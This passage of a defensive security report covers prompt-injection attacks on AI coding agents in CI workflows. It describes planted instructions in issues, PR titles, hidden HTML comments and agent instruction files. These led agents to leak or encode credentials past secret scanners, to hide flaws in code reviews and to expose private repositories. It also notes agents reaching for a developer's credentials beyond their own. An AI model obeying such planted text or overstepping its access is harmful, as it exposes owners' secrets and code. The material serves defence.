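The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. In his tests on a copy of the repository, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the planted instruction every time. After several attempts to reach Cline, he published the details on 9 February in *Clinejection*. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The next day, an anonymous person told Khan they had Cline credentials that still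 worked. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything.

On 17 February, someone used the remaining npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. It was identical to the previous release except that it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program. Cline replaced it after about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity estimated roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The attacker could have used the same token to distribute malware.

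The thief may not have got in through the agent. Khan found signs of cache tampering in nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February, and he calls the issue workflow the most obvious route, though not a proven one.

Cline has since removed the agent and stopped using the cache in jobs that hold publishing credentials. It now publishes to npm through OIDC instead of a permanent token. It also tests whether an old credential has stopped working, because npm's management page had shown no active tokens while the exposed one still worked.

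A short `permissions` block is therefore not enough protection for an agent that strangers can start. The firm also has to check whether any job with valuable credentials loads files that the agent's job could have changed.

### Attacks on the vendors' own agents

In April 2026, security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack he called Comment and Control, developed partly with Johns Hopkins University researchers. It worked against agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, according to his post as reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli Github* (2026).

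Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. Guan planted an instruction in a pull request's title, and the agent posted its model key and GitHub token in a comment. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10, blocked a command the attack used and added security advice to the documentation. It also said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan points out that other commands can read the same secrets, so he recommends allowing only a short list of commands instead of blocking specific ones.

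Google's Gemini action published its model key in an issue comment. Google accepted the report and paid a $1,337 reward, but Guan's post doesn't describe a fix.

The attack on Copilot cloud agent is more relevant to Ana's firm because it got past several of GitHub's built-in protections. Guan hid instructions in an HTML comment inside an issue. A maintainer who saw only the harmless visible text could assign the issue to Copilot. GitHub says it removes hidden text before passing on an issue, but in Guan's test the agent received the hidden instructions. The agent then collected credentials from its machine and committed them to its pull request.

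GitHub had kept sensitive values out of the environment of the agent's shell commands, but those commands could read the environments of other programs on the same machine, which still held the values. GitHub's secret scanner didn't recognise the tokens because the agent had encoded them. The firewall didn't help either, because it has to let the agent send its work to GitHub.

The four stolen credentials came from the process that ran the MCP server. The agent could read what the MCP server held, so the `COPILOT_MCP_` prefix may protect a secret less than it appears to.

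GitHub first closed the report as a known issue. After Guan sent more evidence, GitHub reopened it and paid him $500. It called the exposure an "architectural limitation" and said it was exploring ways to restrict it. Until GitHub announces a fix, administrators should assume that the agent can read every secret in its session.

Researchers from Novee Security presented further attacks at the Black Hat conference in August 2026, targeting the repositories where Anthropic, Google and OpenAI develop their own coding agents. Security Arsenal's *Claude Code & Gemini CLI Prompt-Injection Attack* (2026) reports that someone with no rights in the repository could run code on the runners that Anthropic and Google used by opening an issue. At OpenAI, the same technique gave the attacker control of the next scheduled agent run.

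In Anthropic's case, the attacker could steal GitHub and Anthropic credentials, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*. The vendors had shipped similar default settings to their customers, so other organisations could have the same weakness.

Some of these flaws were in the software around the model. Gemini CLI could run commands from a planted settings file before its sandbox started, and SC Media reports that this flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. Claude Code could contact Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without approval, and an attacker could use those requests to send data out. According to PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)*, the flaws affect versions before 0.39.1 of Gemini CLI, 0.1.22 of its GitHub action and 2.1.163 of Claude Code. Anyone running an older version should update.

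### Eleven attacks on live workflows

Each disclosure shows that an attack can work, but not how agents or defences compare. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested eleven named attacks under similar conditions in *GitInject*. For each run, their software creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a workflow and opens a pull request or issue containing the attack. It then checks what the agent did and deletes the repository.

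The researchers tested five workflows with agents from four providers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Some attacks applied to several workflows, which made 23 combinations, and they ran each one five times for every model they tested it on. Fifteen combinations succeeded with at least one model:

| Attacker's aim | Successful combinations |
|---|---|
| Steal a credential | 5 of 10 |
| Make the reviewer overlook a planted flaw | 5 of 6 |
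| Find out about private repositories | 1 of 3 |
| Run up the model bill | 4 of 4 |

The researchers used live workflows because the outcome often depends on details of a real runner. They compared their results with three benchmarks that simulate the agent's tools. The best, AgentDojo, missed 10 of the 14 attacks that worked on GitHub, and the other two missed all 14.

By default, GitHub's `checkout` action saves the workflow token on the machine so that later steps can use Git without logging in again. An agent that can read files there can find the token, even if the workflow never passed it to the agent. The setting `persist-credentials: false` stops `checkout` from leaving the token there.

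Ana's workflow uses the default. It should have this setting too, once someone has checked that Claude can still push its branch. The setting would remove only one copy of the token, because the action also receives the token as an input.

### Instructions that arrive with the pull request

The most successful attacks used the files in which projects store guidance for agents, such as `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` and `GEMINI.md`. A review workflow normally copies the pull request's version of the repository to the runner, so if the contributor has added or changed one of these files, the agent loads the contributor's version before it starts the review. Nobody on the project has accepted that file, whereas a developer had already adopted the rule files that Liu and colleagues tested.

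The same text in the pull request's description often failed because the agent receives the description as part of the material to review, and newer models are better at refusing commands found there. But the agent receives an instruction file as guidance from the project's owner, and Anthropic's action tells Claude to "always read and follow" it. The model cannot reliably detect that a stranger wrote the file.

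Isbarov and colleagues tested this by putting identical instructions in the file and in the description. In ten of 14 comparisons, the attack worked through the file but failed through the description. For example, all three Gemini models revealed their model key in every run when the request was in `GEMINI.md`, but never when it was in the description.

Another attack tried to influence the agent's judgement. The pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw and a file with instructions for the reviewer to leave that type of code to another team. Claude reviewed the module without reporting the flaw, but found it when the researchers removed the instruction file.

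The next table shows how many attacks worked against each model. It leaves out the attack on the model bill.

| Model | Through a description or issue | Through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
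| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

The model does make a difference. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction-file attacks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model in the study, followed both. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all since announced newer flagship models. With only two such attacks per model, the results can't show whether newer models are generally safer.

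Five runs per attack is also a small sample. When an attack fails in all *n* runs, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the range in which the true success rate lies, is:

upper limit = 1.96² / (n + 1.96²)

For five runs, this gives 3.84 / 8.84, or 43.4%. An attack that failed all five times could still succeed in up to 43.4% of attempts. Fifty failures in a row would lower the limit to about 7%. By the same method, an attack that succeeded in all five runs could have a true success rate as low as 56.6%.

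The result didn't depend on the attacks' exact wording, at least for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers tried ten paraphrases of each of two attacks, and all of them worked through the instruction file and none through the description. Both attacks also worked through the file in every run on GitLab and Hugging Face, using workflows the researchers had written themselves. On Hugging Face, one of them also worked through the description every time, so the protection seen on GitHub may not exist on other platforms.

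It is less clear who could carry out the instruction-file attack in practice. Isbarov and colleagues describe an outsider who opens a pull request from a fork, but their Claude and Codex workflows used the `pull_request` trigger, so the agent would normally have no model key in that case. Someone who can push a branch to the repository, or who has stolen the account of someone who can, doesn't face this obstacle.

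For Gemini, the researchers switched to `pull_request_target`, which does supply the key. The newer restriction on `checkout` should now stop a stranger's instruction file from reaching the agent under that trigger, unless the workflow fetches the code another way.

In September 2026, GitHub's code search found about 30,300 workflow files that mentioned Claude Code Action, 2,200 that mentioned the Codex action and 1,600 that mentioned the Gemini one. These counts indicate how widely people use the actions, but not how many of the workflows are vulnerable.

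### What each defence prevents

Isbarov and colleagues then tested the defences against the nine attacks that use pull requests. They also gave the agents five harmless review tasks to see how much useful work each defence prevented. Both columns count scenarios, each run five times.

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 | Everything |
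| `persist-credentials: false` | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 | Four attacks on judgement, theft of the Gemini key, running up the bill |
| Restricting the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 | Four attacks on judgement, running up the bill |
| Removing Markdown files from the checkout | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 | Both attacks through the description, running up the bill |
| Running only for trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 | Nothing in this test |
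| Letting the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 | Everything, though the agent can't merge |
| First three defences together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 | One attack on judgement, running up the bill |
| First three plus the author filter | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 | Nothing in this test |

The checkout setting is the obvious defence to start with, because it stopped three attacks without blocking any of the harmless tasks. It can't protect the Gemini key, which the agent's own software holds in memory.

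Restricting the tools protected that key by removing the shell commands that could read it, but it also blocked a legitimate task that needed a shell. An attack on the agent's judgement doesn't need a shell, because it succeeds when the agent leaves a problem out of its review. These attacks are the hardest to stop through workflow settings, and a maintainer may see no sign that anything went wrong.

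Removing Markdown files stops the instruction-file attacks in the study, but it also prevents the agent from reviewing documentation. This defence could become incomplete as the tools change. Gemini CLI, for instance, also loads custom commands from files in another format, though the researchers didn't test whether an attacker could use them.

With all three defences in place, the agent can still review strangers' pull requests, and the researchers recommend this combination for projects that want automatic reviews. Two attacks remain possible. One manipulates the review through the pull request's description, and the other increases the model bill with a very long pull request. Each long pull request cost the repository's owner $1.11 when the model complied and $0.32 when it refused, while the attacker paid nothing.

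The author filter stopped every attack because all of them came from people outside the trusted list. The full combination of defences also stopped every attack but completed one task fewer than the filter alone. The other defences are still useful when a trusted colleague copies in harmful text, or when a malicious instruction file is already in the repository.

The filter's drawbacks depend on the project. A public project that relies on outside contributors loses automatic reviews for the people it wanted to help. In "billing", colleagues open nearly all the pull requests, so few reviews would be lost. The filter would also add little protection there if the firm's trusted list included everyone who can open a pull request.

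Requiring a person to approve each run prevents all nine attacks if that person refuses, but an agent whose run is approved is as exposed as before. The researchers therefore treated approval as a different way of working and left it out of the comparison.

The researchers reported the weaknesses to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before publishing. The vendors may have changed their products since the tests, so the table is a better guide to what each defence can do than to which attacks still work.

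### Keeping write access away from the agent

GitHub Agentic Workflows takes a different approach, in which the agent can only propose changes. The system runs on GitHub Actions. As GitHub's *Under the hood* explains, all the programs in an ordinary Actions job share the same access. The new system assumes that someone will manipulate the agent, and separates it from the credentials and from the permission to write:

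1. The agent runs in its own container, an isolated environment on the runner, behind a firewall. It can read GitHub through an MCP server but can't change anything there.
2. Separate containers hold the credentials for the model and the MCP servers, and add them to requests on the agent's behalf.
3. When the agent wants to open an issue or a pull request, it submits a proposal, which the system stores.
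4. After the agent has finished, a later stage checks the proposals and carries out those that pass.

The workflow's author decides in advance which kinds of changes to allow and how many, such as three pull requests per run. Fixed rules also remove secrets and unwanted content such as links. The later stage doesn't use the planted issue to decide what to do, so an instruction in the issue can influence only what the agent proposes.

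If the design works as described, it should stop the four credential thefts among GitInject's pull request attacks. It also addresses the weakness that Guan found in Copilot, where the agent wasn't separated well enough from the programs holding the credentials on the same machine. The article doesn't discuss the Actions cache, so a firm would still need to keep cached files out of its release jobs, as Cline now does.

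The design wouldn't stop the four attacks on the agent's judgement. If an instruction file causes the agent to ignore a flaw, the agent will submit a harmless-looking review, and the rules can't detect the missing warning. The limits on proposed changes also don't prevent a long pull request from increasing the model bill.

Confidential information could also get through the checks if the agent writes it as ordinary text. One of GitInject's issue attacks got Cline's agent to list the owner's private repositories in a public reply. An agent with read access to private material could do the same here. GitHub said it planned further controls that would depend on whether a repository is public and who wrote the text.

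Keeping secrets from the agent also makes some work harder. Coding agents need compilers, scripts and other tools, so GitHub gives the agent a read-only view of the runner's files and hides selected folders. The agent could still see a secret in a folder that isn't hidden. If a task needs packages from a private registry, the firm has to fetch them without giving the agent the registry token. Because the system makes changes only after the agent has finished, the agent can't open a pull request and then respond to the firm's test results in the same run.

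GitHub gives no test results for the design, and GitInject's five workflows didn't include it. But GitInject's software is public, and adding another workflow takes only two files, so a firm could run the same attacks against its own configuration in a temporary repository.

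## Choosing an identity for each task and issuing it

An agent in Ana's terminal, Copilot cloud agent and the Claude workflow in "billing" could all fix the date test, probably with much the same code change, but they differ greatly in what they could reach while doing it. The table assumes that Ana hasn't turned on a sandbox and that only people with write access can start the workflow.

| | Agent in Ana's terminal | Copilot cloud agent | Claude workflow in "billing" |
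|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories it can change | 25 with her token, perhaps more with her `gh` login | 1, on one branch | 1, on any branch the rules leave open |
| Other credentials in reach | Staging role, publishing token, SSH key, tokens for MCP servers | Agents secrets that "billing" receives | The model key |
| Lifetime of the repository token | 90 days | At most 59 minutes | At most 15 minutes |
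| Who can plant text | Anyone whose issue, rule file or package she brings in | The issue's author and people with write access | Anyone who writes in the issue |
| Supervision | Ana, while she pays attention | Nobody during the session; a person reviews the draft pull request | Nobody during the job; Ana reads the branch before opening a pull request |
| Revocation | Ana revokes her token, which also stops her own tools that use it | GitHub revokes the session token; someone has to replace any leaked secret | The token stops working after the job; someone has to replace a leaked model key |

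### Counting repository-hours

A rough way to compare credentials is to multiply the number of repositories each one can change by the hours it remains valid. Ninety days is 2,160 hours, so the results in *repository-hours* are:

- Ana's token: 25 × 2,160 = 54,000
- A one-hour cloud session on one repository: 1 × 1 = 1
- A half-hour pipeline job on one repository: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, or 0.25 for the Claude workflow in "billing", which stops after 15 minutes

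This is most useful for narrowing a credential. If Ana replaced her token with one that covers only "billing" and expires after a day, the figure would fall from 54,000 to 24, and the firm wouldn't need a new account. The shorter lifetime divides the figure by 90, and the smaller number of repositories divides it by 25.

The figure is misleading when a short-lived token comes from a long-lived key. Suppose the firm creates a GitHub App for its agents, installs it in all 40 repositories and leaves the App's private key on a laptop for a year. Each token lasts an hour, but a thief with the key can create new ones all year. That makes 40 × 8,760 = 350,400 repository-hours, more than six times the figure for Ana's token. The calculation should use the longest-lived secret a thief could steal.

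Multiplying also gives the same total for 25 repositories over one hour as for one repository over 25 hours. An attacker's script might copy 25 repositories in minutes, so a short lifetime helps little while the attack is under way. The total leaves out credentials for anything other than repositories, such as Ana's publishing token, which a thief could use to reach everyone who installs the firm's packages.

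The score also leaves out who can influence the agent. If "billing" were public and the firm let strangers start the Claude workflow, the workflow would still score only 0.25, even though anyone on the internet could repeatedly open issues to start new runs, each with a fresh token. Cline's issue workflow would have had a similarly low score, although it could write to the cache that the release job used.

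### Three questions about the task

A planted instruction can do harm only if the agent reads it, has access worth misusing and acts before anyone stops it. The firm can therefore ask three questions about each task:

1. *Does the agent read text from outsiders?* An outsider here is anyone who isn't allowed to do what the agent's credential allows. In "billing" that includes Marek, although he works for the firm, as well as the authors of packages and web pages.
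2. *Does the task need secrets or write access?* This means what the task needs, which may be much less than the agent happens to have.
3. *Is a person watching?* Someone has to see each important action before it takes effect and be able to refuse it. Reading the log afterwards doesn't count.

If the agent reads no text from outsiders, the main risk is that it makes a mistake, and any of the three models will do if the credential is narrow. If it reads such text but needs neither secrets nor write access, it should have a read-only token and run where it can't find a stronger credential, which rules out Ana's ordinary terminal session.

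When an agent reads outsiders' text and also needs secrets or write access, the choice of identity depends on whether a person is watching it. If so, the agent can have access to the one repository, and the person approves each push or public post. Otherwise, the agent should only be able to propose changes, such as a draft pull request or a suggested label, and a person or a fixed rule checks each proposal before it takes effect. If the task can't work that way, the firm shouldn't give it to an agent.

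People are likely to be too quick to answer "yes" to the question about supervision. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares frequent approval prompts to an attack in which thieves send login notifications until the victim accepts one. The post includes no measurements of how often people approve prompts this way, but anyone who expects to be in a meeting while the agent works should answer "no".

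| Task | Outsiders' text? | Secrets or write access? | Person watching? | Suitable identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local debugging | Usually little | Only local files | Yes | Ana's account, with her credentials out of reach |
| Background bug fix | Yes, the bug report | Write access to one branch | No | A cloud agent's bot, limited to one repository and branch |
| Public issue triage | Yes, from anyone | Permission to add labels | No | A read-only workflow token, with a separate job that adds the labels |
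| Dependency updates | Yes, release notes and package code | Write access to a branch, perhaps a registry token | No | A bot for this task alone, limited to a branch |
| Deployment | It shouldn't | Production credentials | Yes, at the approval step | The deployment job's own identity, with no agent in the job |

The answers for local debugging change if Ana asks the agent to read Marek's report or install an unfamiliar package. She should then use the sandbox settings described earlier and check each command that needs the network.

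When an agent fixes a bug in the background, its branch remains a proposal only as long as nothing runs it with valuable credentials. In "billing", the firm therefore has to either keep the approval step for workflows or test the agent's branches in a job that doesn't have the database password.

Adding labels to public issues is a good task for an unattended agent because a wrong label does little damage and is easy to undo. The job that adds the labels can reject any that aren't on a fixed list. Letting the agent write comments as well is riskier, since it could publish something it read elsewhere in the job.

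Dependency updates often don't need an agent, because Dependabot can raise a version number and open a pull request without a language model. An agent becomes useful when the new version breaks the firm's code. To fix the code, the agent has to install the package and run the tests, which executes third-party code on its machine. The malicious Nx packages stole credentials during installation, so the machine should hold no credentials except, at most, a read-only token for the package registry.

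The firm can let an agent write a change to its deployment settings, then have an ordinary job apply the change after a person approves it. An agent that investigates failed deployments needs only read access to the logs, though logs can also contain text from outsiders, such as what a customer typed into a web form.

### Issuing the identity

If the firm wants a separate account for agents that fix tests, the first step is to name a person responsible for it and record that person with the account's purpose, its repositories and the location of its key. A shared mailbox isn't a good owner, because no specific person has to respond when a key leaks. US National Security Agency guidance goes further by recommending a trusted registry of agents and refusing access to any identity that isn't in it, according to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, an article on the blog of the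 vendor Permit.io.

The firm then chooses between a GitHub App, a personal access token and a *machine user*, which is an ordinary user account that the firm reserves for software.

| | GitHub App | Machine user | Personal access token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name on GitHub | The App's, marked as a bot | The account's | The developer's |
| Who decides what it can reach | An administrator who installs it | An administrator who adds it to repositories | The developer, within her own access |
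| What a thief could use | A one-hour token, or the private key that creates such tokens | An SSH key or token, until someone removes it or it expires | The token, until it expires or someone revokes it |
| Best use | Most unattended agents | Tools that need a user account | A short trial by one developer |

The App is usually the best choice. In *Isolated agent identities for Git and GitHub*, the developer emlautarom1 sets one up for agents in about 25 minutes and notes that it doesn't take up a paid seat. A machine user can be simpler. In *Agent Identity for Git Commits*, Poehnelt gives one its own SSH key and adds the account only to the repositories it needs, where the firm's branch rules apply to it as to any other user. But his instructions create the key without a passphrase so that an agent can use it unattended, which means a stolen copy works from any machine.

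The next step is to choose the agent's repositories and permissions. The App in emlautarom1's guide can read and write code, issues and pull requests. It can't delete an issue, even if the developer who owns the App can. A test-fixing agent needs less, perhaps write access to code and pull requests and read access to issues. It shouldn't have permission to edit workflow files. Any GitHub account can install the guide's App, because the guide's author works in repositories that belong to others. Ana's firm should restrict its App to its own organisation and install it only in "billing".

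The private key needs the most protection, and the agent shouldn't be able to read it. A small service can hold the key, check each request and return a token for "billing" alone, since GitHub lets an App request a token that covers only part of its installation. In a pipeline, the workflow token often makes this key unnecessary.

The App's tokens expire after an hour, but its key has no expiry date, so the owner should set a date for replacing it. For a personal access token, the firm should choose the shortest lifetime that covers the work.

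Before anyone relies on the new identity, the firm should check that it can't do what it isn't supposed to do:

| Test from the agent's environment | Expected result | Likely cause of a different result |
|---|---|---|
| Push a throwaway branch to "billing" | Accepted, and the host records the bot as the account that pushed | The agent is using another credential |
| Push an empty commit to the main branch | Refused | The branch rule is missing or exempts the bot |
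| Push a branch to "contracts" | Refused | The token covers too many repositories |
| Push a change to a workflow file | Refused | The App has permission to edit workflows |
| Remove the bot's token and push again | Refused | The agent has switched to someone else's login |

If the branch rule is missing, a push to main could start a deployment, so it's safer to try the push in a test repository with the same rules.

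Before any emergency, the owner should also write down how to remove the identity. For an App, that means suspending its installation, deleting its keys and replacing any other secrets the agent could read. Ideally, the owner would practise this once and confirm that an old token no longer works. Cline, for example, believed it had revoked its npm token when it had deleted a different one.

### Giving a local agent its own token

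Ana can use the same App for an agent in her terminal. She still sees what it does and gives it her uncommitted changes, but its pushes appear under the bot's name. In emlautarom1's setup, the agent runs a small script before each GitHub command:

1. The script works out who owns the repository from the address Git uses for it.
2. It looks for a saved token less than 55 minutes old.
3. If there isn't one, it uses the App's private key to request a new token for that owner.
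4. It saves the token in a folder that only the current user can open, and prints it for the command to use.

The token covers every repository where that owner has installed the App, because the script ignores the repository name. If the firm installed the App in 25 repositories, an agent working on "billing" could push to all of them.

The private key is also in Ana's home directory. Following the guide makes the file readable only by its owner, which keeps out other users of the laptop but not an agent running as Ana. A manipulated agent could copy the key and create tokens long after the task ends.

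A *silent fallback* is even easier to miss. This happens when a command uses Ana's own login because the bot's token isn't available. The agent in this setup is supposed to run commands such as `GH_TOKEN=$(gh-agent-auth) gh issue create`. If the script fails, it prints an error, but the shell still runs `gh` with an empty token. `gh` treats an empty token as missing and uses Ana's stored login, so the issue appears under her name.

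Git can do the same even when the script works correctly, because Git doesn't read `GH_TOKEN` itself. If "billing" has an SSH address, or Git gets its password from the macOS keychain, the push goes out under Ana's account. Both guides also set the commit's author to the bot, so the project history would show the bot's name on a commit pushed with Ana's credential.

The guide warns that an agent may try the developer's credentials if they are on the same machine. It tells the agent that a plain `gh` command is "intentionally broken", but the setup steps don't explain how to break it, so someone who follows them on an ordinary laptop will still have a working personal login.

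Poehnelt's version has a similar gap. The setting `IdentitiesOnly=yes` in his push command makes SSH use the bot's key instead of trying others that Ana has loaded. But if the agent runs `git push` without the prefix, the push uses her key. He relies on a rule file to prevent this. He calls a fully sandboxed environment the "proper" approach but implies that it takes too much time.

A written instruction isn't enough here, because an agent trying to finish its task may look for another way to do it. NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. It also notes that agents can ask users for input through MCP, which someone could misuse to collect passwords. If a push fails and the agent asks Ana to paste a token, she should first find out why the push failed.

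The reliable fix is to run the agent under a separate system account or in a container with its own home directory. The agent must not be able to reach Ana's `gh` login, SSH program or keychain. A program outside the container holds the App's key and passes in a token for "billing" each hour. If something goes wrong, the agent gets an error instead of Ana's access. The token then scores 1 repository-hour, the same as the cloud session, and Ana can still watch the work.

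### How many agents should share an identity

Much of the advice on agent identity favours a separate identity for each agent. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates them. An early draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, required exactly one identifier for each agent, according to *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, an article by the vendor SecureW2. Separate identities give the clearest records and let the firm shut down one agent without affecting others.

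On a code host, though, every account needs an owner, permissions and a key. If 30 developers at Ana's firm each ran two agents, the firm would have 60 accounts to manage. Some would remain after the project ended or the employee left, and forgotten accounts are useful to attackers.

A single account for the whole organisation is much easier to manage, but it needs every permission that any agent needs. The key for an agent that only sorts issues could then create tokens that push code. If that key leaked, the organisation would have to stop all its agents at once.

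For most firms, one identity per role is a sensible compromise. Ana's firm might have separate Apps for fixing tests, sorting issues and updating dependencies, and issue a new token from the relevant App for each task. Two agents that fix tests would share a name on GitHub, so the firm has to record which session received which token. Local agents are an exception, because giving each developer their own App, as emlautarom1's guide does, makes it obvious whose agent opened an issue.

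Readers can't tell from a bot's name alone who wanted the work done. When Wokwi's maintainer had a question about the report Balić's agent had filed, only Balić could answer it. Developers may also ask for work more carefully if their name is on the result, though none of the evidence here measures that.

FedScoop's opinion piece *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that when an agent uses an employee's account, the log can't show which of them acted. It's better to record both names, the bot's as the account that pushed and the person's as the requester. The system that starts the agent should add the requester's name, because a model could get it wrong or follow a planted instruction to change it. Composite identity builds both names into the token. When Ana debugs locally, reads the change and pushes it herself, her name on the push is accurate.

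### The Agent Authenticator proposal

These arrangements all leave a key or token where a thief might copy it. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a way to avoid this based on *passkeys*. A passkey is a secret key, often stored in secure hardware, that a person uses to log in to one website. The browser decides which site the key may be used for, so a fake site can't trick the person into using it. Passkeys themselves don't suit agents, though, because each login needs a human gesture, such as a fingerprint.

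Ganesan's design moves the agent's keys into a separate program, the authenticator, which the agent can't control. For Ana's task it would work roughly like this:

1. The authenticator creates a key for the code host in her laptop's secure hardware. Software can ask the hardware to sign with the key but can't copy it.
2. Ana uses her own passkey to sign a *mandate*, a statement of what the agent may do. It might allow pushes to branches of "billing" until six o'clock and require her approval for opening a pull request.
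3. When the agent tries to push, the software that runs the agent reports which site the connection goes to. The model can't choose this. The authenticator checks the mandate and signs the request.
4. If the action needs approval, Ana sees a description of it on her phone. Her approval covers that action only.
5. The host verifies the signature and the mandate, then issues a short-lived token that is useless without the key in the laptop.

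An agent can pass work to another agent only under a mandate no broader than its own. The authenticator logs each request it signs or refuses, and deleting an entry later leaves a detectable gap.

Nobody has tested this design. Ganesan, an independent researcher, states that he hasn't built a full version and has no measurements of its speed, security or ease of use. He judges that it would have blocked three of five known incidents, including Comment and Control and the Nx attack, and contained the other two, but he describes these judgements as qualitative.

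The Nx judgement looks optimistic because it holds only if the laptop has no credentials on disk for malware to collect. Moving the agent's keys into hardware doesn't remove the tokens that Ana's own tools have saved, so she would have to move those as well.

Ganesan acknowledges that most desktop operating systems can't prove which program requested a signature. His authenticator would sign only for programs it had launched and any programs those had started. Those would include a malicious package that the agent installed, so only the mandate and Ana's approvals would limit it. If Marek's issue led the agent to push harmful code to a branch of "billing", the mandate would also allow that.

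The full design also needs code hosts and other services to verify mandates. For services that don't, the authenticator could fetch an ordinary token and keep it away from the model. Ana's firm can already do something similar by keeping its App's key outside the agent's environment, although the agent still receives the hourly token.

### Standards that are still in progress

The main public projects on agent identity are at an early stage. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) began by requesting comments on a possible project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents, in the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed with design principles. The OpenID Foundation,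 which maintains login standards, advised NIST in its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026). The main IETF document began as a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*.

| Document | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| NCCoE concept paper | Initial public draft from February; the comment period ended on 2 April |
| NCCoE practice guide | Planned |
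| NIST's design tenets | Blog post of 27 October, not a standard |
| NIST's guidelines on protecting tokens (IR 8587) | Final since 15 September |
| OpenID Foundation's reply to NIST | Comment sent on 6 March, not a specification |
| OpenID Shared Signals, for telling other services that access has ended | Final specification since 2025 |
| IETF agent identity draft, now called AIMS | Working-group draft, not yet a standard |
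| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, which lets a firm's login system control an agent's access to other applications | IETF working-group draft |
| OAuth Token Exchange | Published in 2020 |
| DPoP, which ties a token to a key so that a stolen copy doesn't work alone | Published in 2023 |

The NCCoE's work may become the most useful of these for a firm like Ana's. In September the centre outlined a demonstration of agent identity in software development, according to FedScoop. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as open for comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now have to use for AI.) Ryan Galluzzo of NIST said the centre normally starts such projects when standards are much more mature, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. He said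 the concept paper received around 650 responses.

The ten tenets call for agents to have their own identities, traceable to whoever launched them, with minimal and temporary access and a record they can't alter. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST doesn't think current standards and technology fully meet all ten. A vendor that claims to comply with all ten is therefore claiming more than NIST thinks current standards support.

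Kasselman and colleagues mostly explain how to combine existing standards instead of inventing new ones. The IETF group on identities for software adopted their draft. In June, Yaron Sheffer supported taking up the work but said it felt like a "shopping list of standards", and he found it unclear how two of the main sets of standards would work together on permissions (IETF, 2026). A firm can take ideas from the draft, but requiring conformance in a contract would be premature.

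NIST (2026) announced the final token guidelines, which cover subjects such as token lifetime, revocation and logging. However, they concentrate on digitally signed tokens, according to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026). These include the signed statement that a pipeline job uses to obtain a cloud role, but not Ana's personal access token, which has 54,000 repository-hours. The firm will therefore have to rely mainly on its own rules for the scope and expiry of Ana's token.

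## Who may approve code that an agent wrote

Suppose an agent has fixed the date test, and Ana's firm requires one approval before anyone merges a change into the main branch of "billing". The rule is meant to ensure *separation of duties*, the principle that the person who makes a change shouldn't be the only one to approve it. A second person may notice a mistake, and also makes it harder for a dishonest employee, or a thief with an employee's login, to put harmful code into the product.

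GitHub doesn't let the account that opened a pull request approve it, whatever names appear in the commits. When each developer had one account, this mostly kept people from approving their own pull requests. But if a developer's agent has its own bot account, the developer may be able to approve pull requests the agent opened for them, so giving agents separate identities can weaken the rule.

### Five ways to open the same pull request

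The table assumes that the firm requires one approval from someone with write access, that only people submit approvals, and that nobody bypasses the rule.

| How the change arrives | Who counts as the author | Does Ana's approval count? | People other than Ana who must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using Ana's account | Ana | No | 1 |
| Ana's agent using its own bot account | The bot | Yes | 0 |
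| Copilot pull request that Ana requested | Copilot | No | 1 |
| GitLab flow that Ana started | Ana | No, unless she can change the rule | 1 |
| Pull request opened with a workflow token | GitHub's Actions bot | Yes | 0 |

One person has to approve in every row, but in two of them it can be Ana, who asked for the change.

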